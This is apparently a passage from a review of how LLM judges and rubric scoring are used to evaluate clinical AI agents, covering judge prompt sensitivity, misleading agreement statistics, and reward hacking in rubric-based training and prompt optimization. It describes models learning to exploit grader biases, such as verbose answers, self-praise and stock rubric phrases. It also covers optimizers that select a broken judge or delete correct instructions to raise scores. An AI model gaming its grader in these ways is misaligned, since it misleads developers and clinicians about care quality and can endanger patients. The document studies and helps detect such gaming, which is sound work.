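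Gringras attributes the judge's low scores to its rubric, which caps the harm score at 1 if the answer offers at least one workable way forward, and a referral can count as one. Two physicians applied the same rubric to 100 answers and agreed with the judge about as well as they agreed with each other, or better, which supports this explanation. The choice of judge model also matters. On a sample of 351 answers, Claude Opus scored omission harm half a point higher than Gemini 3 Flash, and Gringras found that judges from different developers differ consistently even when they use the same rubric.

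### The judge's instructions

A few sentences in the judge's prompt can change a result more than any plausible improvement in the agent. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited 565 notes that three commercial AI scribes wrote from the same 142 consultations. Claude Opus 5 first searched the notes for possible errors and discarded those it judged unimportant. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each read the note and the transcript and confirmed or rejected the remaining possible errors. GPT-5.4 decided when they disagreed.

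To measure the effect of the instructions, the team took 1,295 possible errors from 115 of the notes and had the same model review them twice. The first instruction was to reject an error if the note was at all defensible. The second was to confirm any error, even a minor one, that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of errors confirmed rose from 9.3% under the first instruction to 79.0% under the second, and the share of notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. If the benchmark score were the share of notes without a confirmed error, the same notes would score 72% under the first instruction and 3.5% under the second.

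Fox and colleagues call the second instruction "lenient" because the grader confirms errors more readily under it, but this makes the grading of the notes harsher. They do not treat either figure as the true error rate. However, two clinicians reviewed 13 of the rejected errors and judged all of them genuine, which suggests that the grader misses real failures under the first instruction. Changing the model had a smaller but still large effect. Under the first instruction, Claude Opus 5 found errors in 27.8% of the notes and GPT-5.5 in 54.8%.

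A stricter prompt does not necessarily make a judge more accurate. In their study of omissions, Fox and colleagues also used 300 clinical texts labeled by physicians. Of these, 156 contained one error, which was never an omission, and 144 contained none. When the prompt also required the text to be complete, the judge flagged 96.8% of the faulty texts, up from 87.8%, and 72.9% of the correct ones, up from 52.8%. The overall pass rate fell from about 29% to 15%, but the judge was no better at telling faulty texts from correct ones.

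Comparing two versions fairly therefore also requires using the same judge prompt for both. Abou Mrad and colleagues add that a provider can update a model without changing its name, which in effect creates a new judge. A developer who has kept the old version's replies can guard against this by regrading them alongside the new ones.

### How 90% agreement can hide every unsafe note

Papers often defend an LLM judge by reporting how often it agrees with clinicians. Abou Mrad and colleagues constructed an example that shows why this is not enough. A judge and a group of clinicians both review 100 notes and decide whether each one preserves an instruction to seek emergency care. A note that doesn't preserve the instruction is unsafe.

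| | Clinicians: unsafe | Clinicians: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 0 | 5 |
| Judge: safe | 5 | 90 |

The judge agrees with the clinicians on 90 of 100 notes but passes all five unsafe ones, so its false pass rate is 100%. A program that called every note safe would reach 95% agreement. If a new version of the scribe eliminated all five unsafe notes, the judge's score for it would fall from 95% to 94.7%, because the judge passes every unsafe note but wrongly fails some safe ones.

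A good judge can make the same number of mistakes. If 50 of the 100 notes were unsafe and the judge missed five of them and raised five false alarms, agreement would still be 90%, but the judge would have caught 45 of the 50. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is 0.80 for this judge and about −0.05 for the one in the table. But kappa combines misses and false alarms in one number, so readers still need the four counts.

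Real judges show the same problem. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested six models on German hospital texts. One task was to find harmful errors in letters to cancer patients. The judges found between 13% and 90% of these errors, depending on the model and the prompt, even though median chance-corrected agreement with experts was 0.84. The judge that found the most errors had the lowest agreement, 0.52, so anyone choosing a judge by agreement alone would have rejected it.

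High average agreement can also hide a category that the judges never use. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether models give in to simulated patients in emergency care. A panel of three judges agreed almost perfectly with two physicians on whether the model had given in, across 95 conversations. One physician also found that the model had avoided the issue in 5.3% of conversations, and the other found this in 10.5%, but the panel never reached that verdict. One of the three judges did reach it in 7.4% of conversations, but the other two outvoted it every time.

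The agreement rate also depends on how agreement is defined. In the study of cancer queries, the judge agreed with one annotator on the accuracy of evidence in 64.8% of conversations and with the other in 62.5%. The study also reports a rate of 80.7%, which counts the judge as right whenever it matches at least one annotator.

### Evidence in favor of LLM judges

Judges do well when they have something definite to check. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini and trained annotators applied the same rubrics and agreed on 95.4% of 3,864 items. But all the answers came from one model, and the overall figure does not show how many unmet criteria the judge passed. Pakull and colleagues cite a study in which an AI checker verified individual statements in clinical text and agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of them, more than any two clinicians agreed with each other.

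A reference answer may help for similar reasons. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians and nine models mark short answers to 3,800 exam-style questions. The physicians could see a reference answer. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' consensus, compared with 0.709 for individual physicians.

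Four of the five models that graded their own answers were more lenient than unrelated models grading the same answers. Most models also favored answers from other models by the same developer. This may partly explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro scored MDIA, which runs on Gemini models, six points higher than GPT-5.4 did.

There is also good evidence on safety. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested whether models keep refusing when a user announces a plan for self-treatment. It reports that GPT-4o, used as the judge, agreed with physicians on 94.3% of 1,200 responses, while the two physicians had agreed with each other on 92.2% before they settled their differences. Nearly half of the responses were unsafe, so a judge that passed everything would have scored far below that. GPT-4o was much weaker on the 48 borderline responses.

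In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a jury of models scored patient-facing agents within one level of clinicians' scores in 79 to 93% of cases and was usually stricter than the clinicians. Agreement was lowest on clinical safety. In *DischargeSim*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked a nurse and a physician which of two simulated discharge conversations was better. The LLM judge matched their preferences 79.6% of the time, not far below the 85.7% agreement between the two clinicians, but the test covered only 49 cases. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* found that a judge's verdicts on answers to surgery questions were close to physicians', but it explicitly does not claim that the two are equivalent.

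These results are consistent with the failures described above. The judges did best when they had a specific criterion or a reference answer, or when bad answers were common enough for agreement to be informative. They did worst on general questions about safety and completeness.

A lenient judge can also put systems in the right order. As long as s is larger than f and both are the same for every system, the system with more acceptable answers gets the higher expected score. *Automated evaluation can distinguish the good and bad AI responses* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2026) compared automated and human rankings of 28 systems that had answered 100 patients' questions about their hospital stays. The automated rankings were based on how closely each answer resembled one written by a clinician, and didn't use an LLM judge. The ranking from the best measure had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau)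 of 0.56 with medical students' ranking of the systems on whether they answered the question. Ignoring ties, the two rankings put about 78% of pairs of systems in the same order.

That is useful for sorting 28 different systems, but two versions of one agent are usually much closer in quality. Comparisons of single texts are even less reliable. When Pakull and colleagues replaced a panel of experts with an LLM judge, the preferred discharge summary changed in 41.7% of comparisons. Swapping the order of the two summaries reversed 17 to 34% of the verdicts, depending on the judge.

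The most direct way to check a reported gain is to estimate each version's false pass rate separately. Clinicians can mark 100 random answers from each version without knowing which version produced them or whether the grader passed them. If 60% are acceptable, each version will have about 40 unacceptable answers, which is enough to distinguish a false pass rate of 0.10 from one of 0.40, but not from one of 0.20. To test whether the grader misses omissions, the developer can also delete an important fact from some of the acceptable answers and see if they still pass.

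## Checking whether the agent was tuned to its grader

A grader's errors matter more once developers use its scores to improve the agent, which they do in two ways. In training, the model writes several answers to the same question, the grader scores them, and a program adjusts the model to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. In prompt selection, a developer or an optimizing program tries several versions of the agent's instructions and keeps the one with the best score. Both methods keep whatever raises the score, whether it improves the medical content or exploits a grader's error, so reward hacking can happen without anyone intending it.

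### Why grader errors accumulate

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat an LLM judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is an error that recurs whenever an answer has a certain feature, while noise varies at random. Noise mostly cancels out in training, because over thousands of comparisons it helps good and bad answers about equally often. Bias helps the same kind of answer every time, so each round of training makes that kind more common.

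Suppose a developer trains an agent against the grader from the earlier example, which passes 20% of answers with a wrong dose but 80% of those with a missing warning. An agent that corrects the dose but still omits the warning raises its chance of passing by 60 percentage points. If the grader passes 95% of acceptable answers, adding the warning raises it by only another 15. Most of the increase in reward therefore comes from producing an answer that is still unacceptable, and the agent has little incentive to add the warning.

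Wang and colleagues tested the effect of biased scoring by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on HealthBench conversations. They added a fixed bonus to the score of every answer with a chosen feature, such as self-praise. Before this training, the model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without a bonus raised the score to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

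In two of the eight combinations of bias and dataset that Wang and colleagues tried, the model never learned to exploit the bonus. They suspect that the feature was too rare in ordinary answers for training to pick it up. In the other six, the model began exploiting the bonus between steps 68 and 478, and it tended to start earlier when the feature often accompanied good answers. A short training run can therefore look clean even though the grader has a flaw that the model would exploit in a longer run.

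Researchers described this pattern before rubric grading became common. According to Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) found that the score a developer optimizes can keep rising while true quality falls. A reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer, has the same role in training as an LLM judge with a rubric.

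### The best of many versions

When a developer picks the highest-scoring of several finished versions, noise tends to inflate the winner's score, because each version has only one score on a limited number of cases. Suppose a team tests 20 equally good versions, and each score has an independent standard error of 2.3 points, as MDIA's does. The highest of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the winner is expected to look about 4.3 points better than it is. The expected inflation is 2.7 points with 5 versions and 5.8 points with 100.

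Shared test cases reduce this effect. If all the versions answer the same 525 cases, an unusually hard set lowers every score alike, and only errors specific to one version can change which version scores highest. In the earlier example of MDIA's change of model, the difference between two versions had a standard error of about 0.7 points, which corresponds to about 0.5 points for each version. With errors of that size, picking the best of 20 versions would inflate its score by only about 0.9 points.

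Selection also exaggerates real differences. Suppose the true quality of the 20 versions varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each score again has an independent error of 2.3 points. The top-scoring version will lead the average by about 4.7 points, of which only 0.7 reflect better quality.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asclepius*, checked whether a clinical agent that runs a simulated emergency department had been tuned to its grader. Each shift has twelve patients, and GPT-4.1 grades the agent's diagnoses, critical actions, timeliness and discharge or admission decisions from 1 to 5. A second AI agent read the scores and records of six shifts and rewrote the clinical agent's operating manual ten times. Yuan and colleagues kept the manual that scored best on those six shifts and tested it on four others. Their complete system beat the baseline by 0.36 on the first six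 shifts and by 0.19 on the other four.

The rewriting did not change the system's library of treatment knowledge or its three helper agents. With the new manual alone, the published averages imply a gain of about 0.27 on the six shifts used for selection and only 0.04 on the other four. With the helper agents alone, they imply a loss of 0.06 on the six selection shifts and a gain of 0.19 on the other four. Chance clearly plays a large part, with 48 patients in the other four shifts, but selection would produce the manual's pattern of a larger gain on the shifts used for selection.

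### Training against a weak and a strong grader

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how far training exploits a grader's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, in four separate runs. Two runs used 12,519 medical questions and two used 19,806 science questions, all with automatically generated rubrics. In each subject, one run used a weak training grader (GPT-4o-mini) and the other used a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). The reward was the share of rubric points that the training grader awarded.

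A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers against the same rubrics. Training did not use the panel's verdicts, so if the training grader passes a criterion that the panel rejects, the pass is probably a grading error.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the model on 300 questions outside the training set. They picked out the newly won criteria, meaning those that the training grader passed now but had not passed at the previous test. The exploitation rate is the share of these that all three panel models reject, weighted by points:

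exploitation rate = points for newly won criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ points for all newly won criteria

If the newly won criteria are worth 200 points and the panel rejects 130 of those points, the rate is 65%. The rate probably understates the problem, because one panel member's approval is enough to clear a criterion.

| Subject and training grader | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
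|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, strong | 92.1% | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science, weak | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong | 92.1% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

A rate of 65% does not mean that 65% of the total gain was false. Training did improve the answers at first: the panel's score for the medical model trained with the weak grader rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250. It then leveled off and ended at 0.36, while the training grader's score kept rising. Answers also vary by chance from one test to the next, so a few criteria are newly won every time, and errors make up a larger share of them once real progress stops. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in exploitation under the weak grader.

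The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with medical experts on about 3,200 verdicts, measuring agreement by macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. The panel members scored 79.7 to 80.9, the strong training grader 80.2 and the weak one 76.3. Although the two training graders were only about four points apart on ordinary answers, the exploitation rate in medicine ended more than three times as high under the weak one. A grader's agreement with experts before training may therefore be a poor guide to how well it resists exploitation during training.

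### The decline on HealthBench

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested both medical runs on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

| Training step | Weak training grader | Strong training grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

Under the weak grader, the score peaked at step 200 and then fell. Mahmoud and colleagues report that it lost 25% of its gain up to that point, but their published scores give 19%. Part of the drop could be chance, since the peak is the highest of ten measurements and so probably a little too high. But the panel's score stalled at about the same stage, and the run with the strong grader kept nearly all of its gain. Each run took place only once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary if repeated.

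At the end of training, the model trained with the weak grader still scored 6 points higher than the untrained one. A developer who reported only the training grader's score would exaggerate a real improvement and miss that the version from step 200 was probably better.

### Three kinds of false credit

GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation for each of the 53,447 false credits in the four runs, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three kinds.

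In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of the criterion. For example, the grader might pass an answer that gives only a drug's dose when the criterion also requires the length of treatment. In 34.6%, the grader credited the answer with something it didn't state. For example, it might pass the criterion "tells the patient not to drive" because the answer mentions drowsiness. In the remaining 29.4%, the grader matched the topic too loosely, for instance by accepting "routine blood tests" where the rubric requires a kidney function test.

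The weak grader gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but both made nearly the same mix of errors, and that mix barely changed during training. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar failure in medical tasks as "vacuous credit", where a judge scores a criterion highly even though the required information or action is missing. These errors fit the earlier finding that LLM judges often overlook missing facts. One practical remedy is to split compound criteria so that the grader checks each part separately.

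### A warning signal from the model's own probabilities

Running the panel takes three calls to leading models for every question at every test. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a cheaper signal in the model under training. They show the model the rubric, have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions, and calculate how probable each answer is for the same model with and without the rubric in view:

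gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

The gap is normally negative because the model could see the rubric when it wrote the answers. It moves toward zero as the model learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. If the model is only learning to exploit the grader, its ordinary answers stop getting closer to the ones it writes with the rubric, and the gap stops closing.

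The gap tracked the panel's score in all four runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak grader, the gap stopped improving partway through training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training grader's score gave no such warning because it peaked at or near the end of every run. In the medical runs with the weak grader, across the three model sizes, stopping at the gap's best point would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training grader's peak. A hospital that buys an agent usually has no access to these probabilities, so the gap is mainly useful to developers.

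### Judges without a rubric

Training can still go wrong when the grader applies the rubric correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong grader and had the three panel models compare its answers with the untrained model's. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it didn't.

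The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on separate qualities. Completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. The answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24, compared with 1.02 on the original questions, and the untrained model won about 57% of the comparisons that had a clear winner.

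*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal for another small medical model and attributes it mainly to adding up points across criteria. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 65.7% of comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%. But in writing tasks, both judges almost always preferred the trained model, so a general dislike of trained models or long answers can't be the whole explanation. No clinicians took part in either comparison, and judges without a rubric also have biases.

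The same work also found direct evidence of tuning to the grader. It compared two judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and one from the training grader's model family, on physician-written criteria kept out of training. The share of criteria that the related judge passed and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed rose from about a quarter before training to nearly half afterward. The related judge's scores still showed a decline in quality, but a smaller one, so a second grader from the training grader's family is a weak check.

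### Prompt selection in legal and code review

Wahi's field report covers several months of automatic prompt optimization in contract review, legal compliance and code assessment. In one early prototype, an LLM judge rated the quality of code from 1 to 5, and an optimizer rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings. The optimizer replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text that the harness could not read, and the harness recorded a 3 for every quality. The mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the optimizer selected the broken prompt as the best. A person discovered the fault afterwards.

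Always giving a rating of 3 can produce a lower mean error than a working judge, because the middle of the scale is never far from the reference rating. If the reference ratings are 2, 3 and 4 and a lenient judge gives 4, 4 and 5, the judge's mean error is 1.33. Three ratings of 3 have a mean error of only 0.67, although they contain no information about the code. A clinical benchmark that replaces unreadable verdicts with a middle score could have the same problem.

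In another case, the optimizer made an agent begin every explanation with standard phrases full of words that the judge scored highly. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects. In a third failure, the agent correctly reported missing tax clauses in a contract, but the reference label wrongly marked this as a mistake, so the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

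Wahi also tried to improve the code judge. It matched the reference ratings on 80% of the 15 codebases used for tuning, but on only 51.9% of all 54. That implies a rate of about 41% on the other 39, although their reference ratings came from a model rather than engineers. The 51.9% was the best result of six rounds and amounts to 28 matches, compared with 25 in the first round. Wahi credits this gain to making the judge give its reasons before its rating, but a difference of three codebases could easily be chance.

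These are one engineer's observations, and all the agents and judges came from a single model family. They show that such failures happen in working systems but not how common they are. Prompt optimization also produced an apparently real gain in Wahi's largest test. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for optimization and by 10.5 points, or only two cases, on 19 others.

### Gains that held up

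Regrading with other judges is the most direct test of whether an agent was tuned to its grader. Yuan and colleagues had four other judges mark the shifts GPT-4.1 had marked, using the same rubric and answer keys. The table shows the gain over the baseline under each judge, pooled over all ten shifts.

| Judge | Overall | Critical actions | Timeliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
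| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

If the new manual had exploited GPT-4.1's mistakes, GPT-4.1's scores should show the largest gains. They do not, and their gain in timeliness is the smallest among the five judges. A Claude model powers the agent and an OpenAI model simulates the patients, so Gemini is the only judge unrelated to both, and its scores also show the gain.

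Regrading cannot detect tuning to the test cases, which would raise the score under every judge. It also cannot reveal an error in the answer keys or a bias that all the judges share. No clinicians checked the results. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), a report on a medical model trained partly with rubrics, also regrades the model's answers with other graders and acknowledges that this does not fully rule out grader bias.

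Two clinical agents trained against LLM judges have also done better in blinded ratings by physicians. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall et al., 2026) trained Gemini 3.5 Flash on simulated consultations, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader. In a blinded comparison on 97 cases, physicians preferred the trained version to the untrained one in 87.6% of cases overall. On the safety of the treatment plan, they preferred the trained version in 42.3% of cases and saw no difference in 54.6%.

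Liévin and colleagues still acknowledge that their automated grading is biased in favor of the trained agent. On AgentClinic, which was not used in training, the agent's diagnostic accuracy rose from 81.4% to 85.6% on one set of cases and from 53.5% to 60.0% on another, but neither gain was statistically significant. The doctors' ratings support the conclusion that the agent improved, but the size of the gain measured by the training grader is less reliable.

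The second agent conducts psychiatric intake interviews. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) had 32 psychiatrists play patients and 15 others rate the transcripts without knowing which version of the agent had produced them. The trained agent was rated higher in 46 of 60 pairs (76.7%), and its clinical skills score rose from 2.32 to 3.04 on a 1-to-5 scale. In a separate automated test on 127 simulated cases, its rubric score rose from 0.379 to 0.706, and it also had an overall advantage with a judge from another model family.

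The trained agent took a median of 60 turns per interview, compared with 8 for the untrained one. Asking more questions produces a fuller history, which gets better ratings, but real patients may not tolerate such a long interview. It is also unclear whether an untrained model told to ask more questions would have done as well. The two studies are not fully independent, since both come largely from Google and share many authors.

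Several differences could explain why these agents improved while the small models in the other experiments got worse in some respects. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a stronger grader than GPT-4o-mini, and in *ResidencyRL* it received the correct diagnosis for each case. The training also deducted points for dangerous advice and for consultations longer than 30 turns. Liévin and colleagues caution that their training was short, so they do not know whether the improvement would continue in a longer run.

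### Signs of tuning

A reader who has only the published results can look for these signs:

- The same grader, or one from the same model family, scored the agent during development and in the final test.
- The developer tried many versions and reports the winner's score on the cases used to choose it.
- The gain shrinks on new cases or under a grader from another family.
- The development grader's score keeps rising after other measures have leveled off.
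- The new replies are much longer, praise themselves or repeat stock phrases from the rubric.
- Unreadable outputs and default scores have become more common.
- Clinicians, or judges without the rubric, prefer the old version's replies.

MDIA shows the third sign. Between versions 1.0.41 and 1.0.53, its score on HealthBench Professional rose by 5.0 points with GPT-5.4 as the grader but fell by 1.5 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some tuning to GPT-5.4 is plausible, though chance and the last version's shorter replies may also have contributed.

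If the developer publishes the replies and the grader's verdicts, clinicians can check the gain directly by reviewing the criteria on which the two versions differ. Suppose the new version meets 120 criteria that the old one missed and misses 60 that the old one met, for a net gain of 60. The clinicians find that the grader was wrong to pass 50 of the 120 and 10 of the 60. If the grader's failing verdicts were correct, the new version gained 70 criteria and lost 50, so the true net gain is 20.

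## Checking what the scoring rule rewards and leaves out

Even if the grader judges every criterion correctly, the score can rise without better care, because the scoring rule sets how much each judgment is worth. When a rule sums points, as HealthBench's does, an answer that misses the most important criterion can make up the points on easier ones. In the earlier blood-pressure example, a reply that listed an ACE inhibitor for a pregnant patient still scored 0.45.

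### How extras outweigh a missed decision

Suppose a patient describes chest pain that suggests a heart attack. The rubric gives 10 points for correct triage, which here means telling the patient to call an ambulance. It gives 3 points for each of eight extras, such as explaining possible causes or advising on diet, so 34 points are available. Answer A gets the triage right and includes two extras. Answer B misses the triage but includes seven extras.

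A: (10 + 2 × 3) ÷ 34 = 47%

B: (7 × 3) ÷ 34 = 62%

Answer B scores 15 points higher, although a patient who follows it may stay at home with a heart attack. LLM judges often fail to detect missing facts, so in practice the omission may lower B's score even less. Making triage worth more than 15 points would put A ahead, but it would have to be worth more than 24 to outweigh any combination of extras.

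Another remedy is to sort the criteria into groups and award a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Triage and A's two extras could form one group worth 16 points, and the other six extras could form two groups of three, worth 9 points each. B misses triage and one of the other six extras, so it completes only one group. A still scores 47%, but B falls to 9 ÷ 34, or 26%.

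The result depends on how the groups are drawn. If one of A's extras swapped groups with an extra that A lacks, A would complete no group and score zero, while B would still earn at least 9 points.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the study that blamed added-up points for a medical model's decline, proposes a grouped rule of this kind and calls it ProRubric:

grouped score = points of groups in which every criterion holds ÷ points of all groups

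A criterion with negative points is met if the answer avoids the fault it describes, and its points count toward the group's total as a positive number.

Grouping criteria changes how much each one adds to a model's score during training. When points are summed, each extra always adds 3 ÷ 34, or 8.8 percentage points. In a group of three, an extra adds points only if the other two are also present. If the model includes each of those two 30% of the time, independently, the third adds 0.3 × 0.3 × 9 ÷ 34, or 2.4 percentage points on average. If it includes each of them 90% of the time, the third adds 21.4 points on average. The model therefore gains more by finishing a nearly complete group than by partly completing several.

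### Higher coverage, less appropriate answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with summed rubric points as the reward, then measured rubric coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Rubric coverage is the share of points an answer collects under the conversation's own rubric. Appropriateness is the answer's score on separate physician-written criteria that were never used in training. These criteria cover whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, for instance whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

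Training the 4B model raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Both post-training scores are averages of three runs. With the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the 4B training was repeated with tests along the way, more than half of the drop in appropriateness occurred within the first 50 of 300 steps.

One test conversation is just "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The first requires the reply to give suitably urgent advice without making the referral hard to find in a long text. The second requires it to ask for the missing facts or explain what to do in each likely situation. A model trained with ProRubric met both criteria in 5,277 characters.

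Models, not clinicians, graded both measures. On HealthBench's set of physician-labeled answers, the main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with individual physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (a balanced F1 score of 0.62, compared with 0.65). The gap was wider on criteria about complex responses (0.45, compared with 0.57). The evidence that appropriateness fell is stronger than the evidence for how much it fell, because the drop was 8 points with a judge from the training grader's family, 19 with GPT-5.6-luna and 28 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

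### Editing answers before training

Before any training, the study also checked what the scoring rule would reward by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions and recording how the reward changed. The table compares summed points with two grouped rules. The first groups the original criteria without changing their wording. The second is the full ProRubric method, in which a language model rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, a condition under which the group earns nothing.

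| Edit to the answer | Summed points | Original criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item from the rubric without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend an unjustified high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Rephrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

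When points were summed, an answer could drop its key advice, mention one extra term and score about 6 points higher. An answer lost no points for recommending a needless, risky test because no criterion penalized it. A harmless rephrasing changed the reward by about a point, so changes of that size mean little.

The small drop in score after the key advice is deleted is harder to interpret. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to each criterion being worth a fixed number of points, but some answers may have repeated the advice elsewhere or already failed the relevant criterion before the deletion. Even under ProRubric, the score fell by only 2.2 points.

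A benchmark's users could check its scoring rule with little effort by deleting the main recommendation from good answers and scoring them again. If the scores hardly move, a gain on that benchmark is weak evidence of better decisions.

### Length and other explanations

The trained model wrote about four times as much as the untrained one, so length is an obvious possible explanation for its higher score. To test this, the study trained further versions of the 4B model, changing one thing at a time.

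| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Summed points | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Summed points, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Summed points, more weight on critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Summed points, strong penalty for departing from the original model | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
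| Original criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| One overall mark for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

Answers written under the tighter length limit were 42% shorter but hardly more appropriate. They also scored about 10 points below ProRubric's longer answers, so length alone cannot explain the difference between the two rewards. They were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's answers, so the experiment does not show what would happen if training kept answers at their original length.

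The extra weight on critical criteria did not help either. The study tripled their weight and removed the points for formatting and duplicates, but only 13.5% of the criteria counted as critical. If all criteria had started with equal weights, the critical ones would have ended up with only roughly 38% of the points. The strong penalty restored most of the appropriateness, but mainly because the model changed so little.

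Grouping the original criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, and ProRubric recovered 10.8. A single overall mark and a variant that gave partial credit for each group both did as well as ProRubric. The benefit therefore seems to come from no longer rewarding every criterion separately, and strict all-or-nothing scoring may be unnecessary. Mahmoud and colleagues attributed a similar decline to rubrics that leave out important faults. Both explanations can be right, since grouping doesn't help with faults the criteria leave out.

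### The limits of grouping

At 36.8, ProRubric's appropriateness is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. One reason is that the groups themselves still add up. In one training example, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turns 32 criteria into four groups:

| Group | Points |
|---|---|
| Recognizing the emergency | 59 |
| Possible causes | 118 |
| Examinations and tests | 36 |
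| Clear communication | 20 |

An answer that completes every group except the one about the emergency would score 174 of 233 points, or 75%. An answer that sends the user straight to hospital but doesn't tell them to avoid eating and drinking would lose all 59 points for the emergency group.

Training on example answers worked better on these two measures. Fine-tuning the same model on a published collection of high-scoring answers, without any reward, brought appropriateness to 66.3 and gave about the same HealthBench score as ProRubric (35.1 and 34.7). But it lowered the score on MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, by 5.7 points, while ProRubric lowered it by almost nothing.

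### Gates and thresholds

A stricter rule makes the essential criteria a condition for earning any points. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) scores each criterion from 0 to 1 and sets the whole reward to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 or if at least two are only partly met. In the chest-pain example, A would keep its 47% and B would score zero.

Such a gate requires someone to label the essential criteria correctly. It can also give a model little to learn from, because many different answers score zero. ProRubric reports a similar problem when all criteria were merged into one group. In about two thirds of cases, every answer the model tried for a question received the same reward.

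ClinConsensus, with its 30 criteria per case, uses a threshold. Zheng and colleagues give no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 criteria. Above that, credit rises evenly:

case score = (criteria met − 9) ÷ 21, or zero if fewer than 10 are met

An answer that meets 10 criteria scores 4.8%, one that meets 20 scores 52%, and only one that meets every criterion scores 100%. The threshold matches the average for physicians' own answers.

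Across 11 models, the average share of criteria met ranged from 39.6% to 52.1%, while threshold scores ranged from 17.8% to 32.9%. Most of this gap follows from the scoring formula, although Zheng and colleagues interpret it as a sign that many answers earn scattered points. GPT-5.2 met 52.1% of the criteria, or an average of 15.6 per case. If every answer had met exactly that many, the model's threshold score would have been (15.6 − 9) ÷ 21, or about 32%, close to the actual 32.9%.

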